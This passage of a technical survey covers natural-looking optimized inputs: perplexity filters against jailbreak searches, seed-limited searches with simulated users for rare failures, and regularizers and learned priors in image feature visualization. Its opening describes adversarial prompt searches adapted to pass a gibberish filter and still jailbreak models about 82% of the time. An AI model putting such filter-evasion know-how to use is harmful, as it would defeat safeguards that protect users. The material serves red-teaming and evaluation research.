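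Boreiko and colleagues applied their bigram score to every stretch of eight tokens, so that a long prompt would not average out a short burst of gibberish. They set the threshold at 38,276 so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The filter stopped nearly all prompts from the two strongest searches they tested when those searches ignored it. After they modified the searches to satisfy the filter, the better one still succeeded 82% of the time on average across ten models, down from 89% with no filter. Much of the protection came only with a stricter threshold, which rejects 5% of ordinary text and cut that search's success against Llama 2 7B from about 62% to no more than roughly 25%.

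The filter would affect some of those users more than others. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 English queries, the original filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 60% of the Hungarian ones, but only one of the English queries. The Finnish text was natural but unlike the mostly English collection used for the counts.

### Asking a judge

Human and machine judges can notice repetition and nonsense that cross-entropy misses. Macocco and colleagues used a language model to rate fluency from 0 to 2, then rated about 1,200 of the same texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their scores were identical to the model's in 85% of cases. For longer material such as test scenarios, *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a "realism win rate", which measures how hard the scenarios are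 to distinguish from real deployment transcripts.

But judges reward what they think good text looks like, and real text often falls short of that. In the study by Meister and colleagues, annotators ranked a model-written text above the human-written one in 37% of comparisons. A judge who sees one input also has little basis for estimating how often inputs like it occur.

### Why a realistic or probable input may still be cherry-picked

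When a search finds an input on which a model misbehaves, a developer would like to know whether ordinary users would have run into the same problem. In *Project*, a short research proposal from April 2025, Fabien Roger argues that the developer can't tell this from either realism or probability.

His example is the record of an AI agent's work, which may contain many timestamps accurate to the millisecond. Roger wouldn't be shocked if some carefully chosen timestamps caused very bad behaviour, much as chosen pixel values can fool an image classifier. With 20 timestamps, the milliseconds alone allow $10^{60}$ combinations, all of which look equally realistic. A search over these combinations could find a failure that would not occur in a trillion real records.

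Requiring the input to be probable cannot exclude timestamps chosen by a search without also excluding real ones, which are just as hard to predict. If all 1,000 millisecond values are equally likely, each timestamp adds 6.9 nats of surprise and 20 of them add 138, whether the values came from a clock or from a search.

Ordinary requests have the same problem as timestamps. A 40-token request at 3 nats per token, which is well within the range that Naous and colleagues measured for real messages, has a total surprise of 120 nats, so its probability is $e^{-120}$, or about $10^{-52}$. Even at UserLM-8b's 1.7 nats per token, the probability would be only about $10^{-30}$. No service will ever receive enough requests to expect that exact one, but services constantly receive requests of this kind because so many different ones are possible.

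What the developer needs is the total probability of all the inputs that cause the failure. If $F$ is the set of those inputs and $p$ is the deployment distribution, the expected number of failures among $N$ inputs is

$$N \sum_{x \in F} p(x).$$

Two prompts might each have a probability of $10^{-52}$ and each cause a failure. The first does so because it asks for a summary of an invoice. One in a thousand requests asks for this, and all of them cause the same failure. The second prompt causes a failure only with its exact wording. In a million requests, the first failure would occur about a thousand times and the second almost certainly never. This difference can't be inferred from the probability or appearance of the two prompts.

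Roger reports that the problem appears even with very short text. He gave an older OpenAI model several examples from a list of short harmful requests and measured the probability of another request from the list. It was around $2^{-30}$, or one in a billion. So even if a particular request from this distribution causes bad behaviour, the behaviour might not appear among a million such requests.

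### Searching over the seeds of a simulated user

Roger instead proposes limiting how many inputs the search can choose from. The developer first trains a language model to imitate benign users' messages. This simulator picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and the random choices are generated from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same message. If the developer expects a million inputs in deployment, the search may use only the messages from seeds 1 to 1,000,000.

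If the simulator is accurate, those messages are a million draws from the deployment distribution. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that cause a failure. The chance that at least one of $N$ seeds produces a failure is

$$1 - (1-q)^N,$$

which is also the chance of at least one failure in deployment. With a million inputs, it is 63% if one input in a million causes a failure, and 0.1% if one in a billion does. Timestamps no longer give the search an unfair advantage, because it can choose among a million sets of them at most, and not $10^{60}$.

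Picking the strongest of these messages is best-of-$n$ sampling, described in the previous section. With a million seeds, the KL divergence of the chosen message's distribution from the simulator's is at most 12.8 nats, however surprising the message is. The number of seeds measures how selective the search was, which perplexity can't do.

The search is slow, however. Seeds 5 and 6 give unrelated messages, so the searcher can't use a good result at one seed to decide where to look next and has to try them all. Roger suggests splitting the seed into two numbers between 1 and 1,000, one that sets the first half of the message and one that sets the second. There are still a million combinations, but a person or a model can read the 1,000 openings and pick, say, the ten most promising. Trying every ending for those ten takes 10,000 continuations instead of a million complete messages.

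Splitting seeds changes the odds of finding a failure somewhat. Suppose a failure depends entirely on an opening that one message in 100,000 has. A million separate seeds would contain about ten such messages, but a set of 1,000 openings would include one only about 1% of the time. If it did, all 1,000 messages with that opening would fail. The expected number of failures is the same, but with split seeds they are concentrated in a few searches, so any one search can easily miss a failure that deployment would reveal.

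In the general version, the searcher can switch to a new seed at any point. When the simulator's text goes in an unhelpful direction, the searcher tries new seeds until one produces a better token. Forcing a token with a probability of 1 in 50 takes about 50 tries, so three such interventions amount to choosing among 125,000 seeds, plus some more to account for choosing where to intervene. Surprising details that the searcher leaves to chance don't add to this number. Roger sketches a way to convert any series of switches into an equivalent number of seeds, and proposes a contest to find bad behaviour with the smallest number. He expected people to beat language models at it by a wide margin. The proposal includes no experiments.

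### How accurate simulated users are

All of this depends on how well the simulator captures the distribution of user inputs. Roger assumes that it does so perfectly, an assumption he calls "somewhat unrealistic, but it's probably fine", though later evidence is less reassuring.

Researchers usually simulate a user by telling an assistant model to play one. Naous and colleagues found that this works poorly, and that better assistants make worse simulators. Assistants write clear, cooperative messages, while real users leave things out and reveal what they want bit by bit. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 real conversations, and it behaves more like a real user. When it replaced an assistant model as the simulated user, GPT-4o's success rate on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

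*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 real people and finds that more capable models do not reliably simulate users more faithfully. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) finds that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when paired with a simulator based on real users' behaviour.

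Even a seed search needs more than a simulator that is accurate on average, because it looks for rare events. Suppose a simulator produces one kind of garbled message once in 10,000 tries, and real users never send it. A million seeds would contain about 100 of these messages. If they caused a failure, the search would probably find it, and researchers would wrongly conclude that users would cause it too. The search would be exploiting the simulator's errors, just as other searches exploit the errors of cross-entropy as a measure of naturalness.

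Some evidence of such mistakes comes from older models. Holtzman and colleagues found that text sampled directly from GPT-2 Large was often incoherent, with a perplexity of 22.73 compared with 12.38 for human text. They attributed this to the model assigning too much total probability to many thousands of unlikely tokens. Excluding the least probable tokens at each step lowered the perplexity to 13.13. In a user simulator, though, this would also remove some of the rare inputs that real users type, which a search for rare failures needs.

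Developers who have real conversations can do without a simulated user. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random conversations from earlier versions of ChatGPT, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured, although one was too low by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live system, such as how tools behaved. Reusing conversations from an earlier model would by itself have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. But this method can only replay past conversations, and a sample of a million has about a 10% chance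 of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

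## Hand-built constraints on optimized images

Cross-entropy and simulated users both measure naturalness with a model trained on real data. Work on images began with simpler, hand-written rules, each capturing one property of photographs. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a rule can penalize differences between them. Each rule prevents one kind of unnatural image but can also hide something that the network responds to.

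### Limits on pixel values

The penalty on squared pixel values described earlier assumes that extreme values are rare in photographs. Yosinski and colleagues apply it by multiplying each pixel's difference from the dataset average by a number slightly below 1 after every gradient step, instead of adding a term to the objective. This keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but the optimization fails if the shrinking is too strong.

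A squared penalty also discourages moderately strong colours, which are common in photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore use a higher power. If $|x_p|$ is the size of the colour vector at pixel $p$, $N$ is the number of pixels and $B$ is a typical size, the penalty is

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \left(\frac{|x_p|}{B}\right)^6.$$

A pixel of typical size adds 1 to the sum, a pixel half that size adds 1/64, and a pixel twice that size adds 64. With squares instead of sixth powers, the last two would add 1/4 and 4. The sixth power therefore penalizes extreme pixels heavily and ordinary ones very little. Mahendran and Vedaldi also forbid sizes above $2B$, but this limit was not enough by itself because pixels tended to saturate.

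These rules treat each pixel separately, so they allow static with moderate values. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) note in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that limiting the range of pixel values suppresses extreme colours without making the overall colours realistic. The rules can also make a feature that responds to very strong contrast look weaker than it is.

Another rule from Yosinski and colleagues sets the faintest pixels to zero after a step, on the assumption that a picture has a main subject and the rest can be blank. This removes clutter, but it can remove a background that the feature uses. They tried 300 random combinations of settings for their rules and picked four by looking at the results.

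### Smoothing

*Total variation* penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Leaving out constants, it is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]^{\beta/2}.$$

The penalty is based on the assumption that photographs consist mostly of smooth patches. The exponent $\beta$ determines how heavily it penalizes sharp edges compared with gradual changes. Suppose brightness rises by 10 along a row of pixels. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 10 whether the rise happens in one jump or in ten steps of 1. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 100 for the jump and 10 for the gradual rise, so it favours blurry edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi still chose $\beta = 2$ because $\beta = 1$ left isolated spikes when they reconstructed images from a layer's activations. With $\beta = 1$, a sharp change adds little to the penalty if the boundary around it is short.

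*Gaussian blur* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency (how closely its crests are packed), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). A blur with a width of one pixel keeps about 95% of the magnitude of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels but only about 1% for one that repeats every two. In their preferred settings, Yosinski and colleagues apply such a blur every four steps. The gradient steps in between can restore some of the detail, so the final image is a compromise between the two.

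*Feature Visualization* points out that both methods discourage real edges along with noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, does slightly better. Nguyen and colleagues found that blur worked as well as total variation when they combined it with random shifts and gradually reduced its width. The early blur helps the search find an overall layout, and later steps can then add sharp detail.

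### Random transformations

A different approach is to look for an image that still activates the feature after small changes. If $\tau$ is a random shift, rotation or change of scale, the search maximizes the average activation

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[a(\tau(x))\right].$$

Each step draws new random changes. Shifting the image alone is called *jitter*. The assumption is that an object stays the same when it moves by a few pixels, whereas fine noise works only when exactly aligned.

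Some detectors' responses change sign when black and white stripes swap places. If the stripes are one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel swaps them, and the average response over the two positions is zero. If the pattern repeats every 40 pixels, the same shift reduces the response by only about 1%.

*Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes hide any preference that depends on exact alignment. For example, if a feature responds to edges at one angle but not to edges two degrees away, the rotations will blur the distinction.

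Another common fault, repetition, can remain even with shifts. Nguyen and colleagues describe images with several ostrich heads and no bodies. The gradient strengthens the heads already in the image and adds new ones. To reduce the repetition, Nguyen and colleagues start with a blurry object in the middle and update the central pixels more than the edges. This suits ImageNet, where most photographs show one central object. But this method may also hide useful information, since the extra heads suggest that the network's ostrich score rises with each head and doesn't depend much on a body.

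### Changing the route of the search

The Fourier transform also allows a different kind of intervention. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search can adjust a list $z$ of wave strengths, which a set of fixed weights $w$ rescales before the inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns them into an image:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of $z$ is multiplied by its own weight. In photographs, the magnitude at frequency $f$ is roughly proportional to $1/f$, so setting $w = 1/f$ gives a typical photograph entries of similar size throughout $z$.

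Let $c = wz$ be the actual strength of one wave, and let $g$ be how fast the activation rises with $c$. The gradient for $z$ is then $wg$, so a plain gradient ascent step of size $\epsilon$ changes $z$ by $\epsilon w g$ and $c$ by $\epsilon w^2 g$. For the same $g$, the strength of a wave with ten times the frequency therefore changes 100 times more slowly.

Rescaling keeps every image available and doesn't change its activation, so the best image is also the same. It only delays the noise, whereas a penalty lowers the score of a noisy image however long the search runs. The delay matters because researchers stop after a limited number of steps, and because the objective has many local peaks. A search that moves mostly along coarse waves can end at a different peak from one that moves along fine waves. Blurring the gradient, rather than the image, works in the same way.

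Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell which effect mattered more. Their searches kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so they had not reached a peak. But rescaling also seemed to reduce the noise when they turned off every other constraint. The number of steps therefore implicitly controls naturalness, and two researchers with the same network and objective may get different images because one ran the search ten times longer.

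*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still optimizes images this way to suppress high-frequency noise, and notes that doing so may change which local maximum the search reaches.

### From weak to strong constraints

*Feature Visualization* orders the approaches from the weakest restriction on the image to the strongest: search with no regularizer, penalties on high frequencies, random transformations, priors learned from data, and dataset examples. According to the article, weak regularization "avoids misleading correlations, but is less connected to real use". Strong regularization gives more realistic images but may bring those correlations back.

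In the earlier example of a bird on a branch, a prior trained on photographs may add the branch even if the neuron responds only to the bird, so it may be unclear whether a detail came from the prior or from the network under study. A penalty on differences between pixels contains no information about birds or branches, so a branch that appears under that penalty probably raises the activation.

The ordering is only a rough guide. A very heavy blur can restrict an image more than a loosely applied learned prior. Fourier rescaling has no clear place in the ordering because it doesn't exclude any images.

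### Fixing the magnitude of every wave

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the Fourier method fails on modern architectures, however many transformations it uses. They applied it to a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches, and made ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. On average, these images had much more energy in high frequencies than photographs do, which the researchers had not seen with older networks such as VGG.

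They suggest that boosting the low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep. This would make sense if rescaling only slows the growth of fine waves, because a gradient that keeps pushing the image towards them will eventually produce them.

Their method, MACO, removes that possibility. It computes the average magnitude $r$ of each wave over a large set of photographs, keeps those magnitudes fixed, and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

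$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[a\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right].$$

Fel and colleagues optimized phase because experiments suggest that people recognize objects mainly from phase. Phase determines where waves line up to form edges. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need for $\lambda$.

They compared MACO with the Fourier method on 500 ImageNet categories, using three measures. The first is the distance between an optimized image and real images of its category, computed from a network's internal activations. The second, FID, compares the statistics of all the optimized images with those of real photographs. Lower values are better for both. The third is how often six other classifiers assign the image to the intended category, averaged here over the six.

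| Network | Method | Distance | FID | Other classifiers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.68 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1815 | 250.25 | 40% |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.68 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1817 | 257.81 | 40% |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.66 | 91% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1837 | 318.15 | 38% |

MACO is better in every comparison, although its FID is only 2% to 8% lower. The large difference in the last column is more persuasive, because it shows that networks with different designs also recognize something in MACO's images.

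Besides the fixed magnitudes, the two methods differ in the transformations they apply. The Fourier method used ten, while MACO used two others, adding random noise and cropping to about a quarter of the image. Fel and colleagues removed these one at a time on FlexiViT and also recorded strength, measured as the category's raw score. The distances below are not comparable with those above, and the rows leave out a mask that hides areas the search barely changed.

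| Version | Distance | FID | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, crops and noise | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO, noise only | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO, neither | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, ten transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier, none | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

This test directly measures the tradeoff. Adding noise and crops makes MACO's images more natural on both measures and cuts their strength by more than half. Most of the measured naturalness in this test comes from the crops and noise, and the fixed magnitudes make surprisingly little difference. Without the crops and noise, MACO's distance is 4% lower than the Fourier method's, but its FID is 4% higher.

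With transformations, MACO's images are both stronger and more natural than those of the older Fourier method, which was therefore not on the Pareto frontier. The experiment doesn't show how well the Fourier method would do with MACO's crops and noise.

An outside comparison gives a less consistent ranking. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, ran both methods on five classifiers as baselines for their own method, which matches statistics of real images. They checked how often each classifier assigned an image to the category it was optimized for:

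| Network | MACO accuracy | Fourier accuracy | MACO FID | Fourier FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.43% | 21.30% | 360.74 | 422.44 |
| ConvNeXt | 66.07% | 60.07% | 62.55 | 59.60 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.20% | 15.53% | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.33% | 25.30% | 946.96 | 990.51 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.87% | 17.03% | 2318.90 | 1983.09 |

MACO was more accurate than the other baseline on four of the five networks but had a worse FID on three. Görgün and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour either. Both did badly for methods that maximize the score of the category they are meant to show. A search can raise that category's raw score while raising another's even more.

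MACO can also miss some of what a feature responds to, because it gives every image the average magnitudes of photographs, even though individual photographs vary. It can't produce a plain grey image or one filled with perfectly regular stripes, because both lack most waves. If a feature responds best to such a pattern, MACO can only approximate it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network uses, including spurious cues.

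### Whether the suppressed detail is only noise

Researchers usually justify suppressing high frequencies by saying they are an artefact of the search, and some of them are. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied the gradients used to mark which pixels influenced a decision. In the classifier ResNet50, high-frequency content rose sharply at each max-pooling operation, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. It also did so in an untrained copy of the network, which had not learned to use any detail. Replacing max-pooling with averaging greatly reduced the effect.

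Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the fine detail in the gradient helps predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. Removing it made the predictions only a little worse, which suggests that much of this detail has little bearing on how the network behaves, though some of it may still be useful.

Other experiments show that fine detail can carry information. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet photographs with the low frequencies removed. The networks reached about 50% accuracy using detail that people can barely see. But they had nothing else to learn from, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks rely on the same detail.

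In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories. For eight selected images, the network classified the original and its high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong, even though the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original to a person.

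These cases are probably not typical. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each image, the low-frequency version reached 75% accuracy on normal test images and the high-frequency version 10%, which is chance. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) likewise finds that classifiers use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

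Networks also differ in how much they depend on fine detail. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), severe smoothing of the test images reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 18.6%, while a classifier for larger, ImageNet-scale images lost only about 7% under a different filter. These drops are an imperfect measure of that dependence because the two filters were not equally severe and smoothed images are unfamiliar to a network.

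For some tasks, fine detail may be the main cue. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) considers networks that distinguish real images from computer-generated ones, partly by high-frequency differences that people can hardly perceive. The researchers apply a bilateral filter to the input images to reduce those differences, so that the network has to rely on visible cues. If the filter were instead used only while optimizing an image for an existing detector, it would hide the cue, but the detector would still use it.

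Researchers can check whether a smoothing penalty removes detail that a feature needs by smoothing the feature's dataset examples and measuring its activation again. If the activation barely changes, the feature probably doesn't need that detail. If it falls sharply, the optimized images may be leaving out something important.

The same constraint can also help some features and harm others in a single layer. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) tuned the constraints by eye on 30 ordinary channels and 30 sparse-autoencoder latents from one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Mild total variation and gradient smoothing improved the channels' images, but the latents' images were "hypersensitive to smoothing", and the final settings for latents used neither. Fourier rescaling of the gradient helped or made no difference in nearly every comparison.

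The constraints did not keep activations within their usual range. One channel reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation, and one latent reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4. The constraints also did not prevent noise on their own. Szokalski and Modrzejewski had to start each search from an image that the model had generated with the feature artificially amplified, because every search they tried without such an image collapsed into high-frequency noise.

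## Image priors learned from data

Hand-written rules like those in the previous section can't specify what a bird looks like. A network trained on photographs can learn this, and researchers use such networks to keep the search within plausible images. The results look much better, but they are harder to interpret because some details may come from the prior rather than from the model being probed.

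### Searching through a generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used one that takes a code of 4,096 numbers (*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, 2016). Two members of the group had already trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer in a classifier, CaffeNet. During that training, a second network learned to distinguish the reconstructions from real photographs, which pushed the generator towards realistic output.

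The search changes only the code $y$. In each round, the generator $G$ produces an image from the code, and the network under study computes its activation $a$ on that image. Backpropagation then carries the gradient back through the image to the code. The objective is

$$a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert,$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. The researchers also limited each number in the code to a range based on its values for real photographs, which improved the images considerably.

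The main restriction is the generator. It produces each image from a code of 4,096 numbers, far fewer than an image has, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of possible images, and training concentrates these around photographs. The search can't produce most static, so no penalty is needed to exclude it.

Codes taken from earlier layers led to repeated fragments, perhaps because each number in them describes only a small patch of the image. The search then has to adjust each patch without any number that represents a property of the whole image, such as how many robins it contains.

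Although the generator was trained on ImageNet, it also worked well for a classifier of places such as ballrooms. The images got worse the more the studied network's design differed from CaffeNet's. Other generators are much narrower. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) uses a face generator to study face-recognition neurons, so its images show faces whatever the neuron responds to.

### The Plug and Play update

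Searches through the generator often ended at nearly the same picture. For the category "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they usually gave a close-up of a single plant against a green background. To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, added a learned prior over codes and some random noise. For a code $h$ and a category $c$, each round applies

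$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(h_t)}{\partial h_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log C_c(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2),$$

where $C_c$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the category. The $\epsilon_1$ term favours plausibility, the $\epsilon_2$ term favours strength, and the last term is noise. To estimate the first gradient, they used an autoencoder, which compresses a code and reconstructs it. The difference between the reconstruction and the original points roughly towards more probable codes.

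The ratio of the first two step sizes, $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$, sets the tradeoff and is the penalty weight $\lambda$ used earlier. Suppose the code is a single number with a bell-curve prior centred on 0, so that the prior's gradient is $-h$, and the target's gradient is always 0.5. Without noise, the search stops where the two steps cancel, at $h = 0.5\,\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$. Equal step sizes give $h = 0.5$, and making $\epsilon_1$ a quarter of $\epsilon_2$ gives $h = 2$. Doubling both step sizes gets the search to the same point faster.

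The older methods are special cases. For example, step sizes of (0, 1, 0) remove the prior, and the search produces the unrecognizable images described at the start. Nguyen and colleagues also varied $\epsilon_1$ while generating planetariums. Without the learned prior, the picture barely changed. With a small $\epsilon_1$, the search moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large one, the prior overrode the category and the images became generic.

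The preferred values were $\epsilon_1 = 10^{-5}$ for the prior, $\epsilon_2 = 1$ for the target and $\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$ for the noise. Such a small weight on the prior probably works because the generator already excludes most unnatural images. The target term's gradient also shrinks once the classifier is nearly certain. In theory, sampling from the reweighted prior would require $\epsilon_3 = \sqrt{2\epsilon_1}$, or about 0.004. The noise used is far smaller, so the procedure is closer to gradient ascent than to sampling.

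The images were still far more varied than before. For a neuron already known to detect faces, they included human faces, dog faces and houses with windows that look like eyes. A separate classifier assigned 59.6% of the category images to the intended category, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. Images within a category were more alike than real photographs were, with an average similarity score of 0.23 compared with 0.10.

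### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. One way to use it as a prior is to optimize its text prompt. *DEXTER* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, searching for a prompt whose images activate chosen neurons. This works poorly when a feature is hard to put into words. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried the method on one latent and reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

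Their own method, EnergyDPS, steers the image directly. At each denoising step, it does the following:

1. Predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. Compute the latent's activation on that prediction.
3. Take the ordinary denoising step.
4. Move the result slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

The target is the reweighted prior, where $p$ is the diffusion model. EnergyDPS only approximates it, because exact sampling needs a generally uncomputable correction at each noise level.

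Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 latents from DINOv3, a large image model. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, so that differences in naturalness would not simply reflect differences in strength. DiffExplainer is another prompt search. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The last column gives the average of four people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how clearly a set of images shares a concept.

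| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 |

EnergyDPS did best on all three measures of quality, but the last column is only suggestive because there were so few raters. One rater scored it only slightly higher than MACO (2.90 against 2.77).

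For one latent, stronger steering moved the images further from the prior, as measured by KID, a distance between two sets of images. Two sets of unsteered images differed by 0.32. Steered images with average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2 differed from unsteered images by 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7. So images from a diffusion model can be sharp and easy to read while being very unusual for that model.

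The strength can also change what a latent seems to mean. For another latent, weaker images showed green courts with painted lines, often with no clear ball. The strongest images consistently showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings, so someone who looked only at those would miss the court.

### Matching the statistics of real images

VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues compared with MACO, visualizes a category using 50 real images from it. Instead of maximizing an activation, it adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have a spread of values similar to that of the real images.

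Suppose one channel has activations of 0.1, 3.0 and 0.5 at three positions in the new image. In the real images, the sorted activations average 0, 1 and 2. VITAL pairs the values by rank, which makes the targets for the three positions 0, 2 and 1, and penalizes the squared differences. Only the set of values has to match, so the object can be anywhere. An image with five ostrich heads would score badly because its head-detecting channels would have too many high values.

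On the classifier ResNet50, VITAL's images had an FID of 58.79, compared with 360.74 for MACO. That comparison favours VITAL, because FID measures the same kind of statistics that VITAL matches. A better test used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with descriptions. CLIP identified the category of 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. For one vision transformer, CLIP identified a larger share of VITAL's images (68.2%) than of the photographs (64.8%). This suggests that VITAL's images for that model are more typical of their categories than real images are, much as the most probable text is more predictable than human writing.

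For a neuron inside the network, the reference images are the 50 image patches that activate it most. These patches may share a background irrelevant to the neuron, so VITAL weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the neuron's response. In a test with 42 people and nine such neurons, participants answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL's images and 88.9% with MACO's.

### Starting from a real image

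*Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes a real photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever in it activates the feature. Leaving out the Fourier transform it uses to represent the image, it maximizes

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \lVert g(\tau(x)) - g(\tau(x_0)) \rVert,$$

where $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images, and $g$ gives the activations of an early layer in the network under study. If $\lambda$ is too small, the image changes everywhere, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes.

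Measuring the distance in an early layer works better than comparing pixels. Faint stripes across a plain background change each pixel only slightly, so a pixel penalty stays small. But edge detectors in an early layer respond to the stripes, so a penalty measured there is larger.

The researchers checked whether the network processes these images as it does ordinary ones. They accentuated 1,751 photographs from 50 categories and, at each layer, correlated the activations these images produced with those produced by real photographs of the same category. With a moderate $\lambda$, the accentuated images' activations correlated more strongly with those of the photographs than the photographs' activations did with one another. Ordinary feature visualizations had much lower correlations with the photographs.

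A study with 298 participants tested whether the images were useful. Participants saw a photograph that activated a neuron and then guessed which of two similar images would activate it more. They were right 50.3% of the time with no further help, 55.9% with the neuron's top dataset example and 58.4% with an accentuated version of the photograph. The advantage over dataset examples is small, and choosing photographs unlike the top example should favour accentuation.

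Accentuation can also add content that was not in the original image. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, features of a bus appeared, although the iguana strongly inhibited that output. They therefore recommend hiding changes in regions that did not contribute to the feature's original response.

### How much comes from the prior

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an optimized image of a lawn mower includes grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to detect grass. This is reasonable under a weak prior, but a generator trained on photographs may add grass even if the neuron doesn't respond to it.

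The mathematics of the reweighted prior shows how large this effect can be. Take two versions of a picture of a bird that are identical except that one includes a branch. Their relative probability is

$$\ln\frac{q(\text{branch})}{q(\text{no branch})} = \ln\frac{p(\text{branch})}{p(\text{no branch})} + \frac{f(\text{branch}) - f(\text{no branch})}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the prior makes the version with the branch four times as probable as the version without it. If the branch doesn't affect the neuron's activation, a sampler will pick the version with the branch 80% of the time. If the branch *lowers* the activation by $\beta$, the sampler will still pick that version 60% of the time, and a search for the single best image will always pick it. So a detail can appear in the picture even though it lowers the neuron's activation.

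The most direct check is to remove the detail and measure the activation again, which gives the second term on the right. *DiG-IN* (2023) does something similar, using one diffusion model both to raise and to lower a neuron's activation in an image. For one neuron, dry grass around a prairie chicken increased in one direction and disappeared in the other. Since the prior is the same both times, the contrast is better evidence than a single image, but it is not conclusive because a change the neuron responds to may bring other details with it.

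Another check keeps the prior fixed and changes the network. Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 categories of normal photographs and 1,000 categories of altered ones. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and rearranged them for the first classifier, swapped their colour channels for the second, and blurred them for the third. With the same generator, images optimized for the altered categories came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, while those for normal categories often looked normal. The generator therefore doesn't force every image to have a natural layout, colours and sharpness. But the experiment doesn't show whether the generator adds grass to an image of a lawn mower.

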